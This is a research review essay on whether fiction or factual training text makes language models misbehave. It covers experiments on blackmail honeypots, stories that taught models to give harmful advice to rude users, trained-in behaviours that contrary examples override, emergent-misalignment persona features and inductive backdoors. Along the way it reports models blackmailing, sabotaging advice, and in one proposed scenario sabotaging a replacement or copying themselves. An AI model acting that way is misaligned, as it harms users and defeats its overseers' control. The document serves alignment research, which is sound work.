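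Models may not treat the imitations as real reports. The instructions ask for "extremely realistic" documents and forbid dates, author names and experts with credentials, because such details would be obvious fabrications. Slocum and colleagues found this realism hard to achieve. The model they started from rated their generated documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning that they were fake. Further revision did not change that, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that it made the documents look more synthetic. If a model can detect that a news article is machine-written, the article may differ less from open fiction for the model than it does for a human reader. But after training on documents about a subject, a model rated them as more realistic than it had before.

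#### Documents and conversations

Kutasov and colleagues' best-matched comparison is between documents and chat. For each set of documents, Claude invented user questions that lightly rephrased versions of the documents would answer. The team then trained one model on the documents and another on the resulting conversations. The content was almost identical, and the amount of text must have been similar.

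Documents did better on tests of factual recall about the constitution and of whether a model makes things up, but their lead was small on open-ended questions about values. The team attributes this to pretraining, which has accustomed the model to learning facts from documents, while chat mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. A model trained on conversations full of unfamiliar claims might learn that the claims are true, but it might also learn that the Assistant tends to invent answers on that subject.

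So presentation can matter even when the content stays the same, which is relevant to genre, although neither version was a story. The comparison measured what a model knew and said about the constitution and did not test for blackmail.

The team wrote about 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these chats cut Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehavior rate on the three honeypots from 22% to about 1%. This result isn't directly comparable to the 19% for documents and stories, because the starting models differed and the 19% covers only blackmail.

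### Which feature of the stories helped

A fair test of genre requires equal content, equal amounts of text and no other difference between the stories and the documents. The story experiments meet none of these conditions. The stories were about the inner life of well-adjusted AIs or about superintelligence, while the documents were about a constitution. The stories totaled 14 or 30 million tokens, and the largest set of documents totaled more than 300 million.

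The writing methods also differed. A base model wrote the first set of stories from a single prompt. Claude produced the imitation web text in five stages. It listed about a hundred types of document, divided these into several thousand subtypes, drafted the documents, rewrote them, and scored them so that the team could discard the weak ones. If either the documents or the stories had performed better, any of these differences could have been the cause.

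Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know what made the stories work. They suspect that the emphasis on psychological health was important, but allow that any stories showing AI as kind and ethical might work equally well. Another of their experiments suggests that the reasons a narrator can give may also matter. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests, which lowered misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

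The stories may have helped because they explain an AI's choices. If so, a well-written report that explained the same choices might have worked too. The team could have tested this by removing the inner monologue from some of the stories and training a model on what was left, but it did not report such a test.

Anthropic also did not train any model on text about badly behaved AIs. Its instructions forbid examples of models that violate the constitution, on the grounds that Claude "could learn that this is how they behave". This is a sensible precaution for a company writing training data for its product, but it leaves a serious gap in the experiment, because whether such examples do harm is what needs testing. A model trained on stories about scheming machines might have become worse, as the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts, or improved, as OpenAI's did on the blackmail test after training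 on documents about misbehaving AIs.

There is also no arm trained on stories without AI. The baseline for the training on 14 million tokens skipped that stage entirely, so some of the improvement could come from training on any fiction in which decent characters handle trouble well, or conceivably from the additional training alone.

### From a remedy to a cause

In a public statement, Anthropic still blamed the blackmail on text portraying AI as evil, and readers took this as a finding. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quoted the statement, linked it to Turner's hypothesis and concluded that a positive view of the world had never been more valuable. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed the cause from internet text to fiction.

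The most detailed objection came from Simon Lermen, in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026). Hyperstition is Lermen's word for self-fulfilling misalignment. Lermen accepts that models pick up behavior from characters in their pretraining text. Anthropic's claim, however, is about one kind of text, and a model could have learned blackmail from stories that have nothing to do with AI. Lermen offers two other explanations that fit the same data:

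- The model had read many stories in which people blackmail each other. The prompt supplied a motive and a secret, and the model cast itself as the disgruntled employee.
- Reinforcement learning had given the model a weak drive to seek power, and the model could see that blackmail would serve it.

In both cases, Lermen argues, a concentrated dose of stories about good AIs could simply have overwhelmed the tendency, whatever its origin.

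Commenters defended Anthropic, saying that what caused the blackmail and how to fix it are separate questions and that the story experiment is relevant to both. One argued that the experiment shows pretraining still influences a model's behavior after standard post-training, which makes text about evil AI a plausible source of the blackmail. Lermen replied that an explanation can fit the data without justifying the confidence of the public statement.

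The commenters have a point, because 14 million tokens of stories unrelated to the tests should have had little effect if the model's general expectations about AI characters didn't influence its behavior in them. The explanation based on reinforcement learning is also somewhat weaker than Lermen suggests, since misbehavior fell during the part of reinforcement learning that Kutasov and colleagues repeated. But the success of a remedy is poor evidence about what caused the problem. The conversations about ethical dilemmas also worked very well, and that doesn't suggest Claude learned blackmail from transcripts of bad advice.

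The argument that science fiction makes models misbehave depends on three claims. The first is that the behavior comes from pretraining rather than post-training, which the Anthropic work reasonably supports. The second is that it comes from text about AIs rather than text about people. The name test is consistent with this, but also with models drawing on text about disgruntled employees. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence. In that experiment, removing most text about AI led small base models to make better choices. The third claim is that the harmful part of the text about AI is the fiction rather than the essays, news and research papers. Kutasov and colleagues have no evidence either way on this.

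Blaming fiction in particular affects which texts people would leave out of training data. Lermen, though sceptical of Anthropic's account, would tentatively leave out Skynet and *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, Harlan Ellison's story about a computer that tortures the last humans alive. Lermen would keep the forum posts that explain why almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to seek more power, since a very capable system could work that out. This filtering by genre may be the right choice, but it rests on reasoning about what a future system could deduce. If today's models learn what to expect of an AI mainly from essays and reports, the policy would keep the more harmful text.

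## Showing, describing and whose behavior it is

Lermen objected to Anthropic that a model could have learned blackmail from stories about people. This objection only works if an AI assistant can pick up habits from human characters, and *Story Imprinting* found that it can. The experiments are also relevant to genre, because stories tend to show behavior, while reports describe it. A story also ties the behavior to a particular character whose manners the reader gets to know, while a report may call its subject only "the system".

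### Helpers who turn on rude people

The researchers wrote sets of 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another on everyday matters. In most of them, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person asking for help suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays calm and friendly but slips in harmful advice. No character is an AI, and under the writing instructions the insults could not mention robots or machines.

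The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three versions of the set, with 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories among the 6,000. The 100 stories made up 1.7% of the set and, at 500 to 1,000 words each, came to very roughly 100,000 tokens. Another model then played a user seeking advice over five turns, often on subjects the stories avoided, such as insulin doses and mortgage payments. In half of the conversations, the user insulted the Assistant partway through. The model playing the user was not told what behavior the researchers were looking for, so it had no reason to coax the Assistant into it.

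After training on the version with 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The original model gave harmful advice to rude users 0.3% of the time, and a model trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time, so training on stories in general doesn't explain the change. In one conversation from these experiments, the Assistant was careful about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user became rude.

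The 16% depends partly on the test, however. An assistant may take back sound advice to placate an angry user, which looks like sabotage but is closer to flattery. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages. In one example, a user mentions having an eight-month-old son, insults the Assistant's writing as dull, and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism, and the insult has nothing to do with either food.

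The table shows the rate of harmful advice to rude users in both tests, for GPT-4.1 and for Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The fixed test covered four situations, so some cells show a range. The 27.5% figure includes only severe cases, so the full rate is higher.

| Training stories | GPT-4.1, open conversation | GPT-4.1, fixed messages | Kimi-K2.6, open conversation | Kimi-K2.6, fixed messages |
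|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Near zero | 2.6% | Near zero |
| All harmless | 0.9% | Near zero | 5.0% | Up to 12.6% |
| 100 with sabotage | 16% | Near zero | 18.6% | 3.2% to 21.5% |
| 2,000 with sabotage | Over 27.5% | 8.4% to 64.4% | 59.9% | 12.8% to 53.1% |

With fixed messages, the 100 stories no longer had an effect on GPT-4.1. Much of the 16% may therefore come from the model backing down, although the sabotage stories must then have made it more likely to back down, since the model trained on harmless stories rarely did. The 2,000 stories still had an effect on both models. On this stricter test, 100 stories also affected Kimi-K2.6, but it was less precise, and after 2,000 sabotage stories it sometimes recommended the dangerous option to polite users too.

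These stories consist almost entirely of demonstration. The researchers asked a model to add neutral narration that didn't comment on what the characters did or thought. No narrator explains that the helper is taking revenge, so the trained model had to learn the pattern from the events. This shows that demonstration alone can be enough. The experiment doesn't show whether a plain statement would also work, because no model was trained on reports saying that insulted advisers sometimes sabotage their clients.

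### A dislike that no character mentions

The spreadsheet experiment kept the spoken advice fixed and changed only the narration, so it tested whether a model can learn an attitude from hints. Two other models screened the stories and rejected any in which the narrator named the helper's attitude. The phrase "a flash of distaste" disqualified a story, but a description of a hand tightening on a pen did not.

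The researchers then asked the trained models whether they would rather help with a spreadsheet task or comfort somebody, presenting the options in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 36% of the time before training and 43% after stories with neutral narration. It did so 66% of the time after stories that hinted, only through descriptions of posture, that the helper enjoyed spreadsheets and disliked giving comfort, and 16% after stories that hinted at the opposite.

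The preference partly spread to related tasks. Models trained on the stories about spreadsheet lovers chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 36% for models trained on the neutral stories. The opposite hints had little effect, with models choosing logic puzzles 32% of the time. Results were similar with Latin and botany, where the hints moved Kimi-K2.6 from 36% to 81% or 22%, depending on their direction.

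GPT-4.1's results were less clear. Hints of enjoyment raised its choice of spreadsheets from 24% to 67%, and the rate fell to 19% after hints of dislike. But the neutral stories also made it choose spreadsheets less often, for reasons the researchers didn't investigate, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the hints. The researchers could detect this problem only because they included a neutral set.

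To compare showing with telling, the researchers would have needed another set of stories with the same conversations, but with a narrator who says outright that the helper dislikes spreadsheets. Their screening removed stories of roughly that kind, which was sensible for their purpose but meant they couldn't make the comparison. The experiment does suggest that fiction might convey more than a report in one way, because narrators routinely describe tone and posture, while an incident report on the same conversation would probably record only the advice.

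### Rival characters with swapped habits

The researchers next asked which characters influence the Assistant most. They put two kinds of character into the same set of training stories and gave each kind its own odd habit. In one such set, a helpful character who hears the words "don't do X" starts talking about bees, while a dismissive character who hears the same words talks about crows. These harmless habits are tracers, which show where a behavior came from. An assistant has no ordinary reason to mention bees when a user asks it not to edit a draft, so if it does, it almost certainly got the idea from the helpful characters.

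Each set had 8,000 stories (about 5.5 million tokens), half for each kind of character. Half of each character's stories contained neither the trigger nor the habit. Both habits competed inside a single model, so the two kinds of character had the same training run, number of stories and later tests.

One habit may still be easier to learn than the other, so the researchers also trained models on stories with the habits swapped, where the helpful characters talked about crows, and averaged the results. For example, models might pick up talking about bees 10 percentage points more readily than talking about crows (an invented figure), whichever character does it. That advantage would go to the helpful characters in one set of stories and to the dismissive characters in the other, so it would cancel out in the average.

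The Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the Assistant takes more from characters that resemble it. The gap was smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was polite but was asking for help instead of giving it. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, and with a different pair of habits, answering rudeness in pirate talk or in Shakespearean English.

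A dismissive character differs from a helpful one in several ways, including how much useful advice it gives. For a tighter comparison, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name and filled it in afterwards, so that the versions differed only in that name. The helper might wear a Yale sweatshirt in one version and a Wichita State sweatshirt in the other. The university played no part in the plot, but GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and that of helpers from other universities 21.7% of the time.

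The elite helpers had the advantage across all three pairs of animals and both amounts of narration, but their advantage ranged from 3 to 28 points. More narration widened the gap for one pair and shrank it for the other two. In Kimi-K2.6, the gap nearly vanished when the researchers made each training step larger. The result is also somewhat at odds with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a source's credibility barely affects what a model believes. However, their documents all supported one claim, while these stories set two groups against each other.

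#### Habits that stay hidden

The Assistant preferred the helpful character, but the model had also learned the dismissive one's habit. When the researchers told the trained model to act bored and unwilling, it switched to that habit. They also trained a model on a character who was sarcastic, wrote lists and ended each reply in French. The more of these three traits they told the model to show, the more it generally took on that character's habit instead of the ordinary helper's.

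If the same holds for stories about hostile machines, a model could learn a lot from them and still look unaffected in ordinary chat. The learned behavior would appear when a prompt moved the model toward a similar character. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail test, that a dramatic situation leads the model to play a different sort of AI.

Whether the character is an AI may matter less than one would expect. *Story Imprinting* briefly reports, without figures, that in preliminary experiments stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. This supports Lermen but is hard to reconcile with the filtering experiment, where removing text about AI improved small models' choices. One possible explanation is that the filtering study asked base models what an AI would do, so text about AIs was bound to matter, while the stories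 changed how an existing Assistant responds to a situation.

### Stories as chats and as plain text

In most of these experiments, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote it. The user's request never mentioned the habit, but the format could still inflate the results, because training on what the Assistant writes changes the Assistant directly. Most of the fiction that commercial models train on is plain text in pretraining, before they have an Assistant.

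As a check, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a model without post-training, on the rival-character stories as plain text. They then used sample dialogues to bring out either a helpful assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather watch television. The assistant favored the helpful character's habit over those of all five rivals. Fred favored the habits of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, but he too favored the helpful character's habit when the rival was polite.

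The affinity effect therefore doesn't depend on the chat format. It may be weak in real pretraining, though, because it became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with the kind of text found in pretraining data. The habit also appeared in a quarter of the training stories, which is far more often than any fictional robot's habit appears on the internet.

### Explaining a rule and working through a case

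Every training text in these experiments was a story, so none of them compares demonstration with description within a fixed genre. Another group of researchers made this comparison in September 2026, using only documents in a factual style. They invented a shipping world in which AI clerks assign voyages to crews. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter that has rules about skill and fairness and never mentions price. In another, they pick the cheapest crew.

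The documents imitate ordinary paperwork such as manuals, incident reports, newspaper articles and minutes. About half explain the clerks' practice in general terms and half work through a case. For example, one company memo explains that when crews tie on the earlier tests, the clerk must prefer the crew with more deferrals that quarter. Another memo, written to the same specification, gives the records of four crews, shows that they tie on the earlier tests, and uses their deferrals to choose one.

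After midtraining on such documents, the models had ordinary conversation training and then were trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. These examples were ambiguous, since a clerk motivated by either one would have made the same choices. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored different crews.

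The table shows how often models followed the charter in those cases. For models in the last column, 2% of the practice assignments showed the clerk violating the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The Gemma models are open models from Google, and GLM-4.5-Air is a Chinese open model with 110 billion parameters. The 12B models trained on 50 million tokens of documents and the larger ones on 190 million, and both totals count four passes through the same text. Models in the rows marked "None" trained on ordinary text instead.

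| Model | Documents about the charter | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Explanations only | 37% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Explanations and worked cases | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Explanations and worked cases | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Explanations and worked cases | 90% | 13% |

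Replacing the worked cases with the same amount of explanation lowered the rate at which the 12B model made the charter's choice from 65% to 37%. A model that had read nothing about the charter made that choice 22% of the time, so the replacement cut the gain over that baseline from 43 points to 15, a loss of about two thirds.

The remaining 15 points are less certain. Each condition had one training run, and 12B models trained without any text about the clerks scored from 18% to 29%, depending on the amount of training. The 43-point gain is much larger than that 11-point spread.

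Removing worked cases from the documents that promoted the cheapest crew barely changed their effect. The 12B model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time when the documents included worked cases and 79% when they didn't. A likely reason is that any model can already find the lowest price, while the charter's order of tests was new and needed practice. If so, demonstration helps most with unfamiliar procedures. Any model trained on novels and court reports is already familiar with lying and blackmail, so a text may affect how likely it is to do them without showing it how.

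#### Rules left out of later training

Seven rules in the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage, but the practice assignments depended on only five. The researchers could therefore test whether a model would apply the other two because it had read about them. The documents, with or without worked cases, did not much improve the 12B model's performance on those two rules. The researchers concluded from the wider set of experiments that a model learns a rule robustly only if it has seen the rule demonstrated, either in the documents or in later training.

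They found a similar weakness with an invented version of the Python programming language. The documents taught eight odd rules, and the later training examples demonstrated four of them. Before training on those examples, the 110-billion-parameter model used the other four rules in 75% of the problems that called for them. After 1,024 examples, it used them in 50%. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. The documents included sample code as well as explanation, so the result shows how later training can weaken what a model has learned but gives little evidence about the effect of description alone.

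### How a few contrary examples changed the motive

The 2% in the last column of the table is 164 assignments, or about 180,000 tokens. They lowered GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 90% to 13%, close to the 5% of a model never trained on text about the charter. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens left the rate at 17%.

The 2% of examples in which the two motives led to different choices all favored the cheapest crew. The other 98% fit both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. The documents were the only evidence for the charter, and a small number of demonstrations outweighed them. The documents also lost most of their benefit when 10% of the examples favored the charter and another 10% favored the lowest price.

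The model trained on the contrary examples could still recite the charter and answer questions about it as well as the other model. Its behavior did not match its answers, as with the models that Jose and Stastny taught to speak well of cheating, so testing it only with questions would have missed the change.

The same researchers reran experiments by Li and colleagues, who had trained models on documents about how a model should behave and then on examples of good conduct, and the documents remained more effective there. With no examples of bad conduct, Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, misbehaved in 6% of the tests if it had been trained on the documents and in 44% if it had not, a sevenfold reduction. When 2% of the examples showed bad conduct, the figures were 31% and 65%, only a twofold reduction. At 20%, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often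 as before any of this training. A developer whose training data contains a few bad examples should therefore expect much less than a sevenfold reduction.

Li and colleagues had also reported that identical demonstrations can teach different values, depending on the documents a model read beforehand. One such demonstration was a liking for cream cheese, which some documents explained by its low price and others by its being American. To test this, the researchers computed an interaction. If T measures how strongly a model shows a value, such as caring about low prices, the interaction is

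T(documents and demonstrations) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

The interaction is positive if documents add more when demonstrations follow them than when none do. If patriotic documents made a model more patriotic by the same amount with or without demonstrations, the interaction would be zero. Across six open models and two values, it was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Documents can change what a model learns from demonstrations, but they don't do so reliably in models of this size.

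*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports an experiment that used both documents and chats to teach good character traits to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The chats, which demonstrated the traits, reportedly instilled them robustly, even in situations unlike those in training.

### Mistaking these effects for an effect of fiction

Suppose an experimenter trains one model on stories in which an AI lies to its engineers in dialogue and another on news reports that mention such lies, and the first model lies more. The shipping experiment gives a reason to doubt that fiction is the cause, since paperwork with worked cases changed a model more than paperwork without them. News reports that printed the AI's messages in full might have made the model lie as much as the stories did.

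The error can also make fiction look safer than it is, if stories contain the behavior less often than reports of the same length. Tice and colleagues suspect that this made their own stories about good AIs less effective.

The choice of characters could mislead an experimenter just as badly. If the reports were about politer AIs than the stories, the affinity effect alone could make factual text look more dangerous. The same effect may have helped Anthropic's stories, because their AI is patient and considerate, much as post-training already teaches the Assistant to be.

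Two such differences could also cancel out. Stories that show a lot of the behavior through a character unlike the Assistant might change a model about as much as reports that show little of it through a character very like the Assistant. The experimenter would find no gap and conclude that genre is irrelevant. Even if the demonstrations and characters were matched, the result could depend on the test, since a model may show a habit learned from an unpleasant character only when the prompt calls for someone unpleasant.

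## Evidence from human-written text and known fictional characters

Language models wrote nearly all the stories, memos and news reports added to training data in the studies described so far. Commercial models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and much of it is fiction. Roland and So cite a count by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* that found about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA models were fiction. A novelist's villain may differ from a generated one in ways that matter for training. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues used human writing, but it removed fiction and nonfiction together.

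### From misbehaving models back to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, started with misbehaving models and looked for the kind of human writing that might explain their behavior. To produce the misbehavior, they trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a second copy of each on sound advice about the same subject. They asked every model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the copies trained on sound advice almost never did.

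The team compared each pair of twins with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of signals called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a mocking tone or a refusal. For each feature, the team calculated

shift = average activity in the model trained on harmful advice − average activity in its twin.

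Both twins had trained on the same subject, such as medicine or law, so changes caused by the subject alone should cancel out. Activity increased in features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and in features that respond to users trying to talk a model out of its restrictions. It decreased in features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity.

A feature can shift without causing misalignment, so the team tested about 30 promising features per model by steering, which means adding a feature's signal to a well-behaved model while it writes. About a fifth made the model misaligned while its answers stayed mostly coherent. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored AI. Steering with it raised the misalignment rate to 62%, above the 35% that harmful advice had produced. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most had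 almost no effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) had already reported a "misaligned persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment.

These features existed before the harmful training, so the models presumably acquired them in pretraining. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so the team used one million pages from an open collection of web text as a substitute, divided evenly among 24 topics. For each of 23 features, it ranked the pages by how strongly the feature responded on average, then examined the top 1,000.

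Some features responded most to villains in role-play and other texts about sinister, manipulative characters. Others responded to domination and coercion, and their top pages included first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes that present the harm as self-defence. Sarcasm features responded to pages on many topics that shared only a mocking tone. Overall, most of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or fan sites' descriptions of fictional characters.

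The features that cause misbehavior therefore respond to both fiction and factual text. A fan site's page about a villain is factual-style text about fiction, like an encyclopedia's plot summary. The sample came from a web crawl and probably contained few published novels, so the ranking is a poor guide to how the features would respond to them.

The team's description of these pages contains little about machines, which fits Lermen's suggestion that a model could learn villainy from stories about people. One Gemma 3 feature may be an exception, because its automatically generated title is "AI Colonization Briefing". When the team suppressed that feature in the Gemma 3 models trained on harmful advice, the models' misalignment rates fell from 25–35% to 4–9%.

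However, the ranking is only a correlation, because a feature for villains will respond to pages about villains regardless of where the model learned it. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test, adding or removing such pages during an earlier stage of training, was beyond their computing budget.

### Training on the pages themselves

The researchers were able to train finished models on the pages they had found and see whether misalignment followed. As a check, they first used the raw top 1,000 pages for each feature, presenting each page as the model's reply to a generic request. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages pushed the models in the expected direction.

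For three features, the team then prepared the material more carefully. For the cleaned pages, one language model wrote a question that each page could answer, and another removed web clutter while keeping the page's content, tone and meaning. For the machine-written pairs, a model used the page only as a starting point for a new question and answer.

The table compares the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 examples of each kind, at the largest training step the team tried. The last row gives the range for the original harmful advice, which had 5,400 examples per subject.

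| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned human-written pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Machine-written pairs based on the pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Harmful advice | 16.7% to 27.5% | 7.1% to 15.4% | 25.4% to 35.0% | 3.8% to 7.1% |

The human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. Large training steps mostly made them ramble, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in this test, gave incoherent answers up to 83% of the time. With smaller steps and half as many pages, the Gemma models stayed coherent but gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

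The machine-written pairs had a larger effect, and the effect carried over between models. The team used Gemma 3's "evil" feature to find pages, then trained Gemma 2 on pairs based on those pages. At an intermediate step size, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time and incoherent ones only 5% of the time.

Part of the contrast in the table comes from the scoring. An answer counted as misaligned only if it also made sense, so a model that mostly rambles can't score high. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after the cleaned pages and about 7% after the machine-written pairs, so the pairs had no advantage. In Gemma 3 the pairs still led, with about 12% misaligned compared to 7% for the pages. Pages chosen at random and cleaned the same way gave similar results to the villainous ones, so the villains probably weren't responsible for Gemma 2's 9%. The team also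 used a single seed, and gaps of a few points might not appear in another run.

### Content against form

To test whether the content of the pages mattered, the team also generated question-and-answer pairs from random web pages. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on these pairs, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected pages. For Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%. Across models and step sizes, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times higher with the selected pages. Vetter and colleagues conclude that content contributes the larger share of the effect. This is true of Gemma 3, but Gemma 2's rate with random pages was more than half its rate with the selected pages.

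It is harder to tell which aspect of form mattered, because turning a page into a pair changes several things at once. The pair has the question-and-answer format used with a finished assistant, and its wording is machine-written. The Assistant's role may also change. When a blog post about a cruel husband is used as the Assistant's reply, the Assistant is talking about cruelty, whereas in a generated pair it may give the cruel advice itself. The pairs' advantage could therefore come partly from the Assistant demonstrating cruelty rather than from machine authorship.

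Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine phrasing was responsible for their result, and suggest testing human-written pairs. As far as they know, every dataset that has produced emergent misalignment through fine-tuning was machine-written. This may be because human writing has a weaker effect, or only because researchers find it easier to generate thousands of examples of bad advice with a language model than to collect them from people.

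They also suggest a possible reason the human pages failed. The model may already have a villainous persona from pretraining, and the generated pairs may attach that persona to the Assistant. Another thousand pages about villains would then add to what the model knows about villains without connecting them to its own role. If so, the failure doesn't show that human writing is harmless, because that writing would have had its effect during pretraining, and a small dose at the end couldn't reproduce it.

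### A character the model already knew

An experiment with a film character fits this interpretation. The Terminator is a killer in the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on benevolent goals that matched the protector's. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead.

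A backdoor is a trigger that switches a model to different behavior. Betley and colleagues call this one inductive because the model had to infer both the trigger and the behavior. It did so from training examples that pointed to a character and from what it already knew about the films.

This is good evidence that a fictional AI can shape a model's conduct through knowledge the model picked up long before, but the model didn't necessarily get that knowledge from fiction. Reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages on the web describe the plot of *The Terminator* in a factual style and often state the year. The model may have learned more from them than from any script or novelisation.

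The same paper describes a similar experiment with a real person. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail was harmful or identified him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Models learn about Hitler largely from history and journalism, so they can evidently learn a harmful persona from factual writing too. The two experiments differ too much to show which kind of source influences models more.

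Vetter and colleagues cite research in which naming a well-known character was enough to make a model act in line with that character's personality, with villains producing hostile behavior. They also cite a study in which safety training limited how faithfully models could play openly malevolent characters. A user's mention of 1984 is therefore unlikely to make a commercial model act like the Terminator. Betley and colleagues' model acted that way only after training that tied it to the character.

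### Wording a prompt as science fiction

A prompt can also bring out what a model has learned from stories, and it is much easier to change than training data. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in the blackmail test treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Mark Keavney's 2025 forum post *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes a slightly different explanation. On this view, a model learns from science fiction that AIs turn against their creators, and it applies that pattern even in situations it treats as real.

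Keavney thought that removing such stories from the training data would be hard and suggested varying the prompt instead. In the proposed scenario, a language model learns that a newer model with different values will replace it. The experimenter would describe this either in the dramatic language of science fiction or in plain words, then ask the model under test either to write a science fiction story about it or to predict realistically what will happen. The experimenter would then count how often the AI in the reply misbehaves, for example by sabotaging the replacement or copying itself elsewhere.

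Keavney then ran a preliminary test that gave ChatGPT and Claude a scenario about a hypothetical language model. The most useful comparison is between dramatic and plain wording when the instruction asks for a realistic prediction. Requests for a story should produce many rogue AIs whatever the model believes, because they are expected in the genre. Keavney argues that if dramatic wording produced more rogue AIs than plain wording in the predictions, a pattern from fiction would be shaping the model's answers outside fiction.

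Even a large difference there would be weak evidence about the effect of the training text's genre. All four combinations go to the same model, which has trained on novels, news and safety research. The experiment varies only the prompt, and a dramatic prompt could bring out something the model learned from an alarming opinion piece. Dramatic wording also tends to add content, such as a threat, a motive or a named character. A model trained only on sober research papers about AIs that resist shutdown might predict more misbehavior when the prompt mentions more reasons for it.

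Finding no difference would be just as ambiguous. A model that had learned entirely from novels that AIs rebel, and applied that lesson everywhere, would predict a rebellion whether the prompt was dramatic or plain. So if the carry-over that Keavney suspects were complete, this test would not detect it.

Predicting what an AI would do is also different from doing it. In the shipping experiment, a model could still recite a charter that it had stopped following. Keavney accepts that measuring real misalignment would be a big improvement. Keavney also doubts that the plain version is necessarily closer to real use, since real situations involve people with names, personal details and colorful language.

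Rewording prompts is more informative when experimenters test models they have trained on different genres. They could then check whether a model trained on stories misbehaves only when the prompt reads like a story, and whether one trained on reports misbehaves regardless of how the prompt reads.

### What novels added to BERT

Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. One version trained only on Wikipedia. The other trained on 500 million words from novels on a self-publishing website, with the rest from Wikipedia. BERT learns by filling in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so they tested both versions by hiding words in passages that neither had seen.

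The version without novels did slightly better on Wikipedia articles, predicting 65% of the words correctly compared with 63%. But the version with novels was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", verbs such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would". It was worse at some first names. Roland and So infer that novels improved the model's ability to keep track of a person through a passage, which is necessary for predicting pronouns.

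On passages from novels, the gap was much larger, 66% against 54%. Roland and So measure each model's average error as a loss, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word. The loss fell from 2.38 to 1.66. They express this gain in bits, a unit of information, and dividing the difference by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about one bit per word. This means that training on novels roughly doubled the probability the model typically gave the correct word.

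Roland and So then looked for the passages where novels had helped most and kept the best one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point, such as a fight, a confession or the discovery of a clue. In one, a woman in a hospital bed reads a man's clenched jaw as a sign that he wants to argue. When they had the models generate sentences, the version with novels produced dialogue about half the time, while the other produced sentences about elections, birds' nests and chart positions.

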